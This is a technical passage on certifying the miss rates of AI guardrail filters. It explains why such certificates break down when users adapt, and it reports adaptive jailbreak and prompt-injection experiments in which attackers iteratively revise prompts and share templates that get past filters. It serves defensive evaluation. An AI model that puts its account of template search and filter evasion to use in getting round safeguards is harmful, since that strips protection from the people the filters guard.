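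With more data, the same loss of accuracy produces more misses, while the number of bits saved stays the same. Lamb and colleagues found this pattern in experiments, where two-bit rounding gave the lowest average limits on the two small datasets and four-bit rounding gave the lowest on the two large ones.

### Results on five guardrail models

Lamb and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion) on four datasets. In Egida, the filter judges model replies to jailbreak attempts, and in BeaverTails it judges replies to ordinary user queries. Aegis 2.0 combines verdicts on the prompt and the reply. Only the OpenAI Moderation set consists of prompts alone, the input a harmful-request filter would receive.

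The table gives the range over the five models. All the figures are overall error rates, not miss rates, and the limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training and certification examples | LoRA-GT limit | LoRA-GT test error | Ordinary LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
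| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

Every limit is above the test error of the filter it covers. The gap is less than two percentage points on BeaverTails and around 20 on Egida, because the penalty for description length on Egida is spread over only 792 examples.

Ordinary LoRA's bounds were all vacuous, guaranteeing nothing better than guessing. On BeaverTails, its filters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. Even the shortest description comes to about 1.8 nats per labelled example, so the bound on a filter's error rate would still be about 84% if it made no errors on the sample.

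The size of the frozen model made little difference. Lamb and colleagues compared five kinds of adapter in 40 combinations of model, dataset and error measure. In 39 of them, ranking the adapters by description length gave the same order as ranking them by certificate.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy from compact adapters as generally slight, which is truer of BeaverTails than of the other datasets. On Egida, switching from ordinary LoRA to LoRA-GT raised Qwen3Guard-0.6B's test error from 8.7% to 16.8%. On Aegis, the same switch raised Llama Guard 3 1B's error from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the increase was there before quantisation, so finer rounding wouldn't remove it. A developer who adopts LoRA-GT to get a certificate may therefore end up with a filter that makes twice as many errors.

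### Comparison with held-out data

Lamb and colleagues also held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and calculated a plain limit from the held-out part. The PAC-Bayes limit was tighter when they held out very little, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out limit became tighter than the PAC-Bayes limit when they held out around 10% of the data on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two limits stayed within three percentage points of each other.

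Ten per cent of Egida is only 79 examples. The previous section's break-even formula also predicts an early crossover. For a filter with no misses and a KL divergence of 63 nats, PAC-Bayes gives the tighter limit only if the developer would otherwise hold out less than 4.5% of the data. Longer adapters, like those with the best certificates on Aegis, lower the crossover further. The comparison also slightly favours PAC-Bayes, because Lamb and colleagues used a Chernoff-type held-out bound instead of the exact one.

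The test results from Lamb and colleagues support holding data out. They used none of Egida's 196 test examples, about a fifth of the data, for training or for choosing the LoRA-GT settings. Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA-GT made 28 errors on these examples, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 19% on its error rate, half the 38% in its PAC-Bayes certificate. Qwen3Guard-0.6B with ordinary LoRA made 17 errors. Its limit is about 15%, even after a Bonferroni correction for the six LoRA settings compared on the test set, while the PAC-Bayes limit for LoRA-GT on the same model is 37%.

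PAC-Bayes would still be the better choice if holding out a tenth of the data made the filter much worse, but the evidence for this is weak. In one experiment with Llama Guard 3 1B, Lamb and colleagues trained on 90% of the data and used the rest to choose the adapter's settings. The average test error was 20.9%, against 21.7% when they trained on all the data and chose the settings with the lowest certificate. The gap was larger on Egida, where the errors were 16.8% with held-out data and 20.4% with the certificate.

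Lamb and colleagues argue that an error limit computed from held-out data gives no information about why a filter generalises, since a 1,000-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter with the same held-out error get the same limit. The reason matters to a researcher, but someone issuing a certificate needs only the limit.

### Retraining on the same audit

The method has a clearer advantage when the developer keeps reusing the same labelled data. Because the bound holds for every description at once, the developer can read each missed request, retrain the adapter and certify it again. In the previous section, a developer who submitted 20 versions and saw only the number of misses each time got a limit of 10.5%. With an 80-bit adapter and the same 20 misses, the limit is 6.2% after any number of rounds, even if the developer has studied every request in the sample.

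The description length also prevents the developer from getting a good certificate by memorising the audit. The word-for-word blocklist from the previous section misses nothing in the sample, but if it takes 8,000 bits to describe, the upper limit on its miss rate is 94%.

### A certificate for the miss rate

The developer can certify the miss rate directly, instead of deriving it from a bound on overall error, with few changes to the method. The developer can still train on harmful and harmless requests together, but counts only the misses among the m harmful ones and divides the description length by m. The bound remains valid because the harmful requests are themselves an i.i.d. sample and the prior doesn't depend on them.

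The smaller sample makes the description more expensive. The table assumes an 80-bit adapter that misses 1% of the harmful requests.

| Harmful requests, m | Exact limit, filter fixed in advance | Free-λ limit, 80-bit adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.56% | 24% |
| 2,000 | 1.45% | 6.2% |
| 20,000 | 1.12% | 2.1% |

With 2,000 harmful requests, even a filter that misses none of them has a certified miss-rate limit of 3.5%, so the sample is too small to certify a miss rate of 1% or less.

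Training would also have to change, because Lamb and colleagues train on both kinds of item without giving misses extra weight. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) studies classifiers that must keep their error on one class below a target. Its method requires the training error on that class to be below the target by a margin proportional to 1/√n⁻, where n⁻ is the number of examples in that class. A developer could also move the blocking threshold after training. If they use the audit data to choose it, the description has to include the threshold, and a choice among 256 values adds eight bits.

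### Training the prior on part of the data

A prior can use some of the labelled data, as long as the developer calculates the bound on the rest. The developer splits the sample in two, trains a first filter on one part and centres the prior on that filter. Training then continues on all the data, but the certificate uses only the m₂ examples in the other part. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) shows that the Seeger–Langford bound then holds with the trained prior in place of P and m₂ in place of m. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) traces the technique to Seeger.

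Suppose the company trains the prior on 1,000 of its 2,000 harmful requests, and further training produces a filter whose KL divergence from that prior is only five nats. If this filter misses 10 of the other 1,000 requests, the free-λ limit is 3.4%, compared with 6.2% for an 80-bit adapter certified on all 2,000. But if the company had stopped training after the first 1,000 requests and that filter had also missed 10 of the rest, the exact held-out limit would have been 1.7%. Further training lowers the certified limit only if it removes enough misses to offset the added KL divergence.

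*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that a prior trained on data can turn a vacuous bound into an informative one. Alquier describes a result by Dziugaite and Roy that avoids splitting the sample. With a small correction to the bound, the prior can depend on the whole sample if the procedure that chooses it is differentially private, meaning that no single example can affect the outcome much.

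### What voids the certificate

The most serious risk is that the frozen model was trained on requests in the audit sample. Training on similar requests is allowed, since the prior can depend on the distribution D as long as it is independent of the sample. But if the model memorised a fifth of the sample and makes no errors there, the observed error rate will be a fifth too low, and a larger sample with the same proportion of overlap won't correct it.

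Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the frozen models' training data, but outsiders can't easily check this. *TRACE* (2026), which compares guardrail models, lists Qwen3Guard's training data as in-house and Llama Guard 3's as in-house plus one public dataset. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples, and uses OpenAI Moderation, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails for evaluation. This is only partly reassuring, because Lamb and colleagues certify on the public training splits of Aegis and BeaverTails, which a developer could train on while avoiding the test splits.

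*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that the training data of one guardrail in its comparison overlapped with at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompt set. An auditor who relies on another company's frozen model should use requests collected after the model's release.

The certificate is also void if the description leaves out any choice the developer made using the sample. Choosing among K options, such as adapter sizes, rounding levels or frozen models, adds log₂ K bits to the description, rounded up. A choice among 1,000 options adds only 10 bits, but the developer has to remember every choice. The wording of the filter's instructions is easy to forget, and it has to go into the description unless the developer fixed it before using the sample.

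The certificate covers only the filter that the description reproduces. If a developer certifies the two-bit adapter but deploys the more accurate version from before rounding, the deployed filter has no certificate. The same is true if the developer updates the frozen model. The certificate also applies only to the distribution that was sampled. Lamb and colleagues dropped Egida and Aegis items with prompts longer than 5,000 characters, so their certificates for those datasets don't cover such prompts.

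If the requests change but the filter doesn't, the filter is fixed before the new audit, so the developer can use the exact held-out limit, which has no penalty term for describing the filter.

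## Why the certificate does not carry over to users who adapt

In the running example, an audit of 2,000 harmful requests finds 20 misses and supports an exact limit of 1.45%. Suppose the developer releases the filter, people work out how to get past it, and a month later it misses 30% of the harmful requests it receives. The certificate may still be true of D, but users' requests now come from a different distribution.

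### Three ways the link breaks

Suppose the true miss rate on D is exactly 1% and the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text.

People may write different requests because of the filter. If 10,000 people each read an online guide to beating it and send only one harmful request in the recommended style, these requests can be i.i.d., but they come from a new distribution, D′, which depends on which filter the developer released. A fresh audit of requests drawn from D′ would give a valid certificate for as long as the guide stays the same.

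A user may also choose what to do next based on the filter's earlier verdicts. In the simplest case, the user draws prompts from D until one passes and then stops. This takes 1/R attempts on average, or 100 when R is 1%. Half of such users succeed within 69 attempts and 90% within 230, and everyone who keeps trying eventually succeeds. The filter still stays within its certified limit, because each user contributes one miss and an average of 99 blocks, which keeps the miss rate over many users at 1%.

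Finally, users repeat and share what works. Suppose the prompt that passed is a template that gets any harmful question past the filter, and the user uses it for every request from then on. On average, the filter misses 37 of that user's first 100 requests and 901 of the first 1,000. For anyone who receives the template from a friend, the miss rate is 100% from the start.

### What exchangeability would still permit

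Independence is a strong condition, and an auditor might hope to manage with exchangeability alone. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that shows what this would allow. In an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes/no outcomes, the probability of any particular run of N outcomes containing k misses is

$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_N]=\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{N-k}\,d\mu(\theta)$$

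for some distribution μ. The sequence behaves as if chance first picked a miss rate θ from μ and then generated every outcome independently at that rate.

A filter's miss rate θ might depend on which jailbreak is popular, and be 0.5% in most months but 20% in a bad one. Requests within a month are then dependent, because a miss makes it more likely that the month is a bad one and that the next request will get through too. But if the audit and the live requests come from the same month, they share one θ. Given θ, the audit is an i.i.d. sample, so the exact limit is at least θ with 95% probability. This is true for every θ, so the certificate also holds when θ is random, even though the requests are not independent.

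We can derive a finite version without a theorem. Suppose that 300 audit requests and one live request are exchangeable. If the filter misses exactly one of the 301, the missed request is equally likely to be in any position. The probability that the filter misses none of the audit requests but misses the live one is therefore at most 1/301, or about 0.33%.

Adaptive users break exchangeability as well as independence. If a user's 1,000 requests were exchangeable, every ordering of 99 blocks and 901 passes would be equally likely. The user who searches for a request that passes and then repeats it always produces the ordering with all the blocks first. An auditor who sampled this user's first 99 requests would find no misses, even though the filter would miss all 901 requests that followed.

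*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) keeps exchangeability by applying it to whole conversations, so the turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way. Its method halts a conversation when a running safety score falls to a threshold set using recorded attacks. The developer chooses the probability that it halts a new attack before the user sees a harmful reply. If the developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and each tries her best, their conversations are exchangeable even though each attacker adapts as she goes.

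However, when the guard halts an attacker's conversation, she can start another using what she has learned, and the new conversation is no longer a fresh draw. The guarantee can also fail against new techniques. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

### How far the miss rate can move

If D′ is unrestricted, no finite audit can certify a miss rate below 1 on D′. If the filter allows even one harmful prompt, users could all send that prompt, and the miss rate would be 1. The audit cannot rule out such a prompt, because the limit stays above zero even when the audit finds no misses. Even a true miss rate of zero on D would not show how the filter handles prompts that never occur under D.

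An auditor therefore has to assume something about how far D′ can lie from D. One measure is the KL divergence, here between two distributions of requests rather than between posterior and prior. Let A be the set of harmful prompts that the filter allows, so that R = D(A) and the live miss rate is R′ = D′(A). The divergence is a sum over prompts, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D'\|D)=\sum_{x\in A}D'(x)\ln\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)}+\sum_{x\notin A}D'(x)\ln\frac{D'(x)}{D(x)} .$$

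By the log-sum inequality, a consequence of Jensen's, merging all the prompts in a part into a single item can only make that part smaller. The allowed prompts therefore contribute at least R′ ln(R′/R), and the blocked ones at least (1−R′) ln((1−R′)/(1−R)). Adding these gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(R'\,\|\,R)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(D'\|D).$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when every allowed prompt becomes more common by the same factor and every blocked prompt becomes less common by the same factor. For a given filter and divergence, nobody can improve it without knowing more about the shift.

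To use the inequality, the auditor takes R as known, or as at most B, and finds the largest R′ that satisfies it. The binary-KL inversion in a PAC-Bayes certificate goes in the opposite direction, using the first rate to bound the second.

| KL(D′‖D) in nats | Highest live miss rate if R = 0.1% | Highest live miss rate if R = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 22% | 36% |
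| 2 | 39% | 58% |
| 4.6 | 75% | 100% |

A shift of one nat is not large. Users shift by exactly that much when they discard 63% of the prompts in D and keep drawing from the rest. If they discard only prompts that the filter blocks, the miss rate rises from 1% to 2.7%. To reach 36% with the same one-nat shift, they would have to favor the prompts that pass. At 4.6 nats, which is ln(1/R), they can draw from D restricted to the prompts that pass, so every prompt they send gets through. A user who keeps drawing from D until a prompt passes ends up with a prompt from exactly this restricted distribution, without knowing anything about the filter beforehand.

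*Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes the general approach of reporting the worst case over all distributions within a stated divergence of the one sampled. The stated divergence is hard to justify. *Robust Validation* (2020) models shifts in a randomly chosen direction and requires coverage to hold for most directions. That is reasonable for weather or hospital data, but not for an attacker, who looks for the worst direction.

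Another problem with the KL divergence, which matters for text, is that it is infinite if even one user in a million sends a prompt that has zero probability under D. The inequality then gives no limit. Total variation distance avoids this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any set of prompts, so R′ can exceed R by at most that distance. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the matching rule for prediction sets, whose coverage falls by at most the distance. If the distance is 2%, a miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 3%, even if the new prompts are entirely unfamiliar. The auditor still has to know the distance to calculate this limit.

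Reweighting the audit sample doesn't avoid the problem either, because no weight can make up for a type of request that the sample doesn't contain. Reweighting can correct for a change in how common a known type is. If that type has become three times as common, an auditor can count each audited example of it three times. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds its certificate on weighted data of this kind.

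### Repeated attempts at the same request

Suppose a user makes 100 attempts at one harmful request, and each is a fresh draw from the same variations in wording that the audit covered. If every attempt at every request had the same 1% chance of passing the filter, the probability that at least one of the 100 would pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real requests differ. The filter may recognise one request in any wording and be easy to fool about another. Let p be the chance that a random variation of a particular request passes. Across requests, p averages R. Attempts at one request are exchangeable but not independent, with p in the role of de Finetti's θ, and the chance that at least one passes is

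$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

The function inside the brackets is never below p, so the average is at least R. It also curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average is at most the value at the average. Hence

$$R\;\le\;\Pr[\text{at least one of }n\text{ attempts passes}]\;\le\;1-(1-R)^n .$$

Both ends are possible, as is anything between them:

| How requests differ, with R = 1% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
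|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests always pass, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% of requests pass one time in ten, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Every request passes one time in a hundred | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

An auditor who makes one attempt per request can't tell these cases apart, because in all of them the auditor observes independent misses at a rate of 1%. The auditor therefore has to assume the worst case and put B into the upper formula. With B = 1.45%, the limit for 100 attempts is 77%.

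Certifying that at most 5% of harmful requests get through in 100 attempts would require a one-attempt miss rate of at most 0.051%, and an audit of 5,841 harmful requests without a miss. The auditor can instead measure the 100-attempt miss rate directly by sampling 59 harmful requests, making 100 attempts at each and counting a request as missed if any attempt passes. If the filter misses none of the 59, the exact 95% upper limit on that rate is just under 5%. This takes about as many filter runs, but only 59 requests need labels, provided that the variations don't change whether a request is harmful.

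The 63% applies to attempts drawn blindly, so an attacker who learns from each verdict can exceed it. The next section reports the results of repeated-attempt tests, including the one Jawad and colleagues ran on their certified filters.

### A minority that adapts

Perhaps most harmful requests still come from people who make no effort to get past the filter. Let a be the share of harmful traffic from users who adapt, and suppose the worst, that all of it gets through. If the remaining requests still follow D, then

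$$R'\;\le\;(1-a)B+a .$$

With a = B = 2%, the limit is 3.96%. A larger audit can't bring the limit below a, the added share, as with the earlier correction for harmful requests left out of the audit sample.

The share a is measured in requests, and users who adapt may send far more of them than others. If 990 ordinary users each send ten harmful requests, and ten other users each search for a template and then repeat it, sending 1,000 harmful requests each, those ten make up 1% of the users but send about half of the harmful requests. With a 1% miss rate on D, the filter then misses about 46% of all harmful requests.

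A developer also cannot easily estimate a from the logs. Users who are still searching for a way past the filter leave a trail of blocked requests, but those who have copied a working template do not, so they look like ordinary customers.

Monitoring could also fail to detect the change in overall traffic. Suppose a is 2%, R is 1%, and the adaptive users pick only from prompts that already occur in D. The miss rate rises to 3%, but the KL divergence between the old and new traffic is only 0.013 nats.

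### Strategic classification

These formulas take the users' behaviour as given. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) derives it from incentives. In the paper's game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, sees the classifier and may alter an input before it is classified, at a cost that depends on the change. Contestant alters the input if some change would get it accepted and would cost less than acceptance is worth. The paper's opening example is a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their homes, which leads parents to buy books that nobody reads.

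Translated to a filter, a user with harmful request x looks for the cheapest version y that the filter allows and that still serves the purpose. If c(x, y) is the cost of the rewrite and v the value of getting through, the strategic miss rate is

$$R_{\text{strat}}=\Pr_{x\sim D}\Big[\min_{y:\,f(y)=\text{allow}}c(x,y)<v\Big].$$

Strategic risk is never below R, because a request that already passes needs no rewriting. More importantly for an auditor, it is still a probability over D, because the users' original intentions are i.i.d. draws and the adaptation is a fixed rule applied to each. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) defines strategic risk this way and pairs it with an empirical version computed on a sample. So if an auditor could find the least-effort allowed rewrite that gets each sampled request past the filter, the number of requests whose rewrite takes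 no more effort than the user is willing to make would be a binomial count, and the exact limit would apply without change.

That would be difficult, because the auditor would need to know c and v and search all possible wordings at least as well as the users do. Any rewrite that the auditor overlooks and a user finds makes the count too low. A later section restricts the search to a stated set of rewrites, which makes the problem manageable but limits what the certificate covers.

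If a user draws blindly from D and each attempt costs c, getting through costs c/R on average, so the search is worthwhile when v is larger than c/R. At one cent per attempt and a miss rate of 1%, the average cost is a dollar. The original certificate therefore has a modest meaning even against people who adapt. If R is at most 1.45%, a blind search takes at least 69 attempts on average, and a filter with a tenth of the miss rate would cost ten times as much to beat. But once a search succeeds, others can use the resulting template for free.

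Users have less reason to make a change that defeats their purpose. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using a cost model that assigns a high cost to removing a malware link because the message is useless without it. Their classifier, which anticipates such changes, was more accurate than a standard support vector machine even when there was only a little gaming and the cost model was inaccurate. They also prove that, for general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier of this kind is NP-hard, which makes it intractable for large problems as far as anyone knows.

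Hardt and colleagues think keeping a classifier secret would not help for long, because details can leak and outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions, such as a filter's verdicts to block or allow requests. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that users often know something about the classifier but not everything, whereas most earlier results assumed full knowledge. A cost model based on full knowledge may therefore describe the users of a new filter poorly.

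The developer also has incomplete information, because logs collected after release contain users' rewritten prompts but not the originals. The developer therefore has to guess how many users started with a prompt the filter would have blocked. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner in the same position, who sees only the altered input and knows neither the original nor how much effort the change took. Its examples include spammers who edit emails to evade a filter.

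### When the filter shapes its own traffic

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the cost function and describes only the distribution D(f) that each model f induces, which is the distribution of the data that arrive when f is in use. The paper defines the performative risk of f as its loss on D(f), and the decoupled risk as the loss of one model on the data that another model induces. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework.

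Let R(f, g) be the miss rate of filter g on the harmful requests that users send while filter f is in use. An auditor who tests a new filter before release, on traffic collected under the old one, estimates R(old, new), but a customer needs R(new, new), the new filter's miss rate on the requests users send once it is in use.

The gap between R(old, new) and R(new, new) can be as large as 100 percentage points. Suppose users of the old filter have settled on templates that it always allows, so R(old, old) is 100%. The developer retrains on those templates, and the new filter blocks 99% of them. An audit on the collected traffic then correctly finds that R(old, new) is 1%. If the new filter allows any other template, users can move to it, and R(new, new) can return to 100%. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the technique reported in June 2026 is a decoupled one, measured on prompts that people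 found against the earlier filter.

Developers usually respond by retraining again, and Perdomo and colleagues study when this process converges. Their main theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones). For these, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. A stable model is one that is already the best choice for the data it induces. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A filter that can block only one of two jailbreak styles without too many false alarms would alternate in the same way if users always switched to the other style. If it were retrained monthly, an audit on last month's traffic would show no misses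 even though the filter was missing every current jailbreak.

A count of misses is not smooth, and users who find one phrasing blocked may jump to a quite different one, so the theorem's conditions look doubtful here. A stable filter could also have a high miss rate, because stability means only that retraining on its own traffic wouldn't improve the filter.

If traffic settled at D(f), the auditor could sample from it and certify f in the ordinary way. Lamb and colleagues note that for a fixed filter this takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model induces the same data whenever it is deployed, while a filter's users keep learning. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) criticises the common assumption that people respond fully as soon as a model changes, and instead lets them adapt at their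 own pace. An audit in the first week after release may measure the filter on users who have only partly adapted.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a guarantee for this situation. They start from a threshold so strict that it causes no losses, which for a filter means blocking everything, and loosen it in steps. At each step they draw a fresh sample from the data that the current threshold induces. They accept a looser threshold only if

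$$\text{observed loss}+\text{confidence width}+\tau\times(\text{reduction in threshold})\;\le\;\text{target}.$$

The last term on the left, which they call a performativity guard, allows for the users' reaction. Suppose the target miss rate is 2%, the observed rate at the proposed threshold is 0.5% and the confidence width is 0.6 percentage points. This leaves 0.9 points for the reaction. The developer can then lower a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.09 if τ = 0.1, and by at most 0.009 if τ = 1.

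The guarantee requires τ to exceed the true sensitivity, which for misses can mean the largest change in the miss rate per unit of threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest estimating its range from domain knowledge. They tested the method on predictions of credit default, where applicants have limited ability to change their finances. A harmful-request filter has no such natural limit. If lowering the threshold slightly lets one reusable template through, the live miss rate can jump from zero to 90%, and with a τ large enough to allow for that, the developer could never lower the threshold.

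### Whether known jailbreaks answer the objection

Lamb and colleagues allow D to include jailbreaks because the i.i.d. condition restricts how the audit sample relates to later requests, not what the requests contain. Jawad and colleagues write that their bound does not cover adaptive adversaries, and that a shift in the mix of attacks or in the user population can invalidate the certificate. These positions are compatible because a sample full of jailbreaks can be i.i.d., and a user who picks each prompt after seeing the filter's last verdict can still send requests that do not follow the distribution the sample came from.

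Adding known jailbreaks to the audit does limit the miss rate on them. If they make up a share s of D, that miss rate is at most B/s, since missed jailbreaks can't outnumber total misses. With B = 1.45% and s = 10%, the limit is 14.5%. Auditing them separately gives a tighter limit. Suppose the filter misses none of 300 ordinary harmful requests and none of 300 jailbreaks. If the auditor splits the allowed chance of a wrong certificate equally between the two groups, they can certify a miss rate of at most 1.22% for each. That limit applies to any mix of the two, so it would still hold if many users switched from ordinary requests to known jailbreaks.

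The certificate holds only while users pick jailbreaks from the group at random, as the auditor did. Suppose the group consists of 500 published templates and the filter allows five of them, so its miss rate on a random template is 1%. Once the filter is in use, users give up on the 495 templates it blocks, and more of them turn to the five that work. Within weeks the filter could be missing every jailbreak it receives, even though all of them come from the list the auditor sampled.

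The developer doesn't need a sample to test a list of 500 templates. Running the filter on all of them would find the five it misses, and retraining might teach it to catch those too. If the retrained filter caught all 500, its miss rate would certainly be zero however users chose among them, but that result wouldn't cover any new template somebody wrote.

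## How far measured miss rates move under adaptive attack

Several papers have each tested a defence on fixed prompts and then against attackers who revise their prompts in response to it. Most report the attack success rate, the share of harmful tasks on which the attacker gets the harmful result within a set number of tries. This rate depends on both the filter and the model behind it, so it has to be compared with the rate when there is no defence.

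### Jailbreaks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing defences on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 is an input filter, while SafeHarbor retrieves safety rules from a stored memory of risks. The static tests used the plain requests and a set of adversarial prompts prepared in advance. In the adaptive tests, two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, queried the defended model and refined their prompts based on its responses, with a fixed query budget for each request. The table shows attack success with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the defended model.

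| Defence | Plain requests | Prepared prompts | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| SafeHarbor | 15.0% | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |

In the Llama Guard row, attack success rises from 8.2% on prepared prompts to 97.9% against AutoDAN-Turbo. But it also rises from 25.6% to 98.0% with no defence, so much of the increase comes from the model itself complying more often. Comparing each figure with the undefended one in the same column shows the filter's effect. Llama Guard cut attack success by 89% on plain requests, 68% on prepared prompts and 20% against X-Teaming, and made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo.

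Le and colleagues repeated the adaptive tests on two models that are harder to jailbreak, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. With Llama Guard in place, the attackers succeeded on 15% to 29% of requests. The filter again helped unevenly, reducing attack success by less than 5% for both attackers on GLM-5.2 but by 45% for X-Teaming on Kimi K3.

The defence that Le and colleagues propose held up better on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with attack success rates of 3.1% for the prepared prompts, 17.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 7.8% for X-Teaming. It writes new safety rules after successful attacks, so it changes during the test, and a certificate for one version would not cover the next. In a separate run on GLM-5.2, they froze the rules after the first 100 requests. X-Teaming's success rate was then 13.4%, compared with 9.4% when the rules kept changing and 23.4% with no defence.

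### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, but in an indirect prompt injection someone else plants instructions in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page or an email. A filter for indirect injections reads the retrieved text, so its miss rate measures something different from the miss rate of a harmful-request filter.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. They ran five fixed attacks on 420 cases and six adaptive attacks on 40, then took the success rate of the most successful attack of each type against each defence. With Qwen3-4B as the model, the average of these rates across the defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive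 ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

Two of the seven defences are filters. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rose from 5.7% to 50.0% with PIGuard and from 31.2% to 57.5% with PromptGuard. The undefended model also reached 57.5%.

The 40 cases are not a random sample of the 420. He et al. chose ten from each part of the benchmark, looking for cases in which at least one fixed attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. PIGuard's 5.7% corresponds to 24 failures in 420 cases, and if all 24 were among the chosen 40, the static rate on those cases would already be 60%. That is an extreme assumption, but it means that the rise from 5.7% to 50.0% cannot all be attributed to adaptation. The sample is also small, so 20 successes in 40 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 66%.

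Averages over all the attacks, set beside the undefended model, give a fairer comparison.

| Model and filter | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PromptGuard | 4.6% | 13.8% |

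The undefended rates hardly change. On Qwen3-4B, the rate with PIGuard rises from a tenth of the undefended rate to slightly above it. Choosing vulnerable cases should raise the rates with and without a filter by similar factors, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap closes. These averages are good evidence that the adaptive attackers removed most of the protection the two filters had given, though the size of the change is uncertain.

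Some of the other defences held up better. MetaSecAlign is a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, and its highest rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 4.5% to 25.0%. The defence designed by He and colleagues, also a fine-tuned model, stayed below 10% against each of the six adaptive attacks. As with Le and colleagues, the designers of the best-performing defence also ran the test.

### Persistence and learning

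Two experiments help to separate the effect of trying repeatedly from the effect of learning from the filter's responses.

Le and colleagues counted the attempts AutoDAN-Turbo needed on each of 100 harmful requests. With no defence, it succeeded on 98 requests, after a median of three attempts. With Llama Guard, it succeeded on all 100, after a median of four attempts and a mean of 5.7. With SafeHarbor, it succeeded on 93, and those successes took a mean of 7.9 attempts.

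The Llama Guard run therefore took about 570 attempts to produce 100 successes, a rate of 17.5% per attempt, which is about twice the 8.2% for the prepared prompts. Most of the apparent jump from 8.2% to 100% comes from counting requests that eventually got through instead of attempts. An auditor's miss rate therefore depends on which of the two is counted.

Persistence with the prepared prompts still doesn't account for the result. If each attempt were a fresh draw from those prompts, with an average success rate of 8.2%, the repeated-attempt formula in the previous section would allow success on at most 29% of requests within four attempts. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on at least half. The difference may not all come from learning, because the prepared prompts may be weaker than AutoDAN-Turbo's opening attempts.

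Jawad and colleagues tested persistence without adaptation, with an attacker who kept trying variants of an injection but never used one verdict to choose the next. They prepared variants of each of 30 prompt injections from their BIPIA test data and used the same variants against every filter. An injection counted as missed at N attempts if the filter allowed any of its first N variants. The filters were all GPT-4o mini with different system prompts. Two ordinary prompt optimisers, MIPROv2 and GEPA, wrote one prompt each, and CRISP wrote another, which it had certified at a 10% miss rate.

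| System prompt | Miss rate, one attempt | Attempts allowed | Range from the formula | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 40 | 37% to almost 100% | 80% |
| GEPA | 33% | 100 | 33% to almost 100% | 80% |
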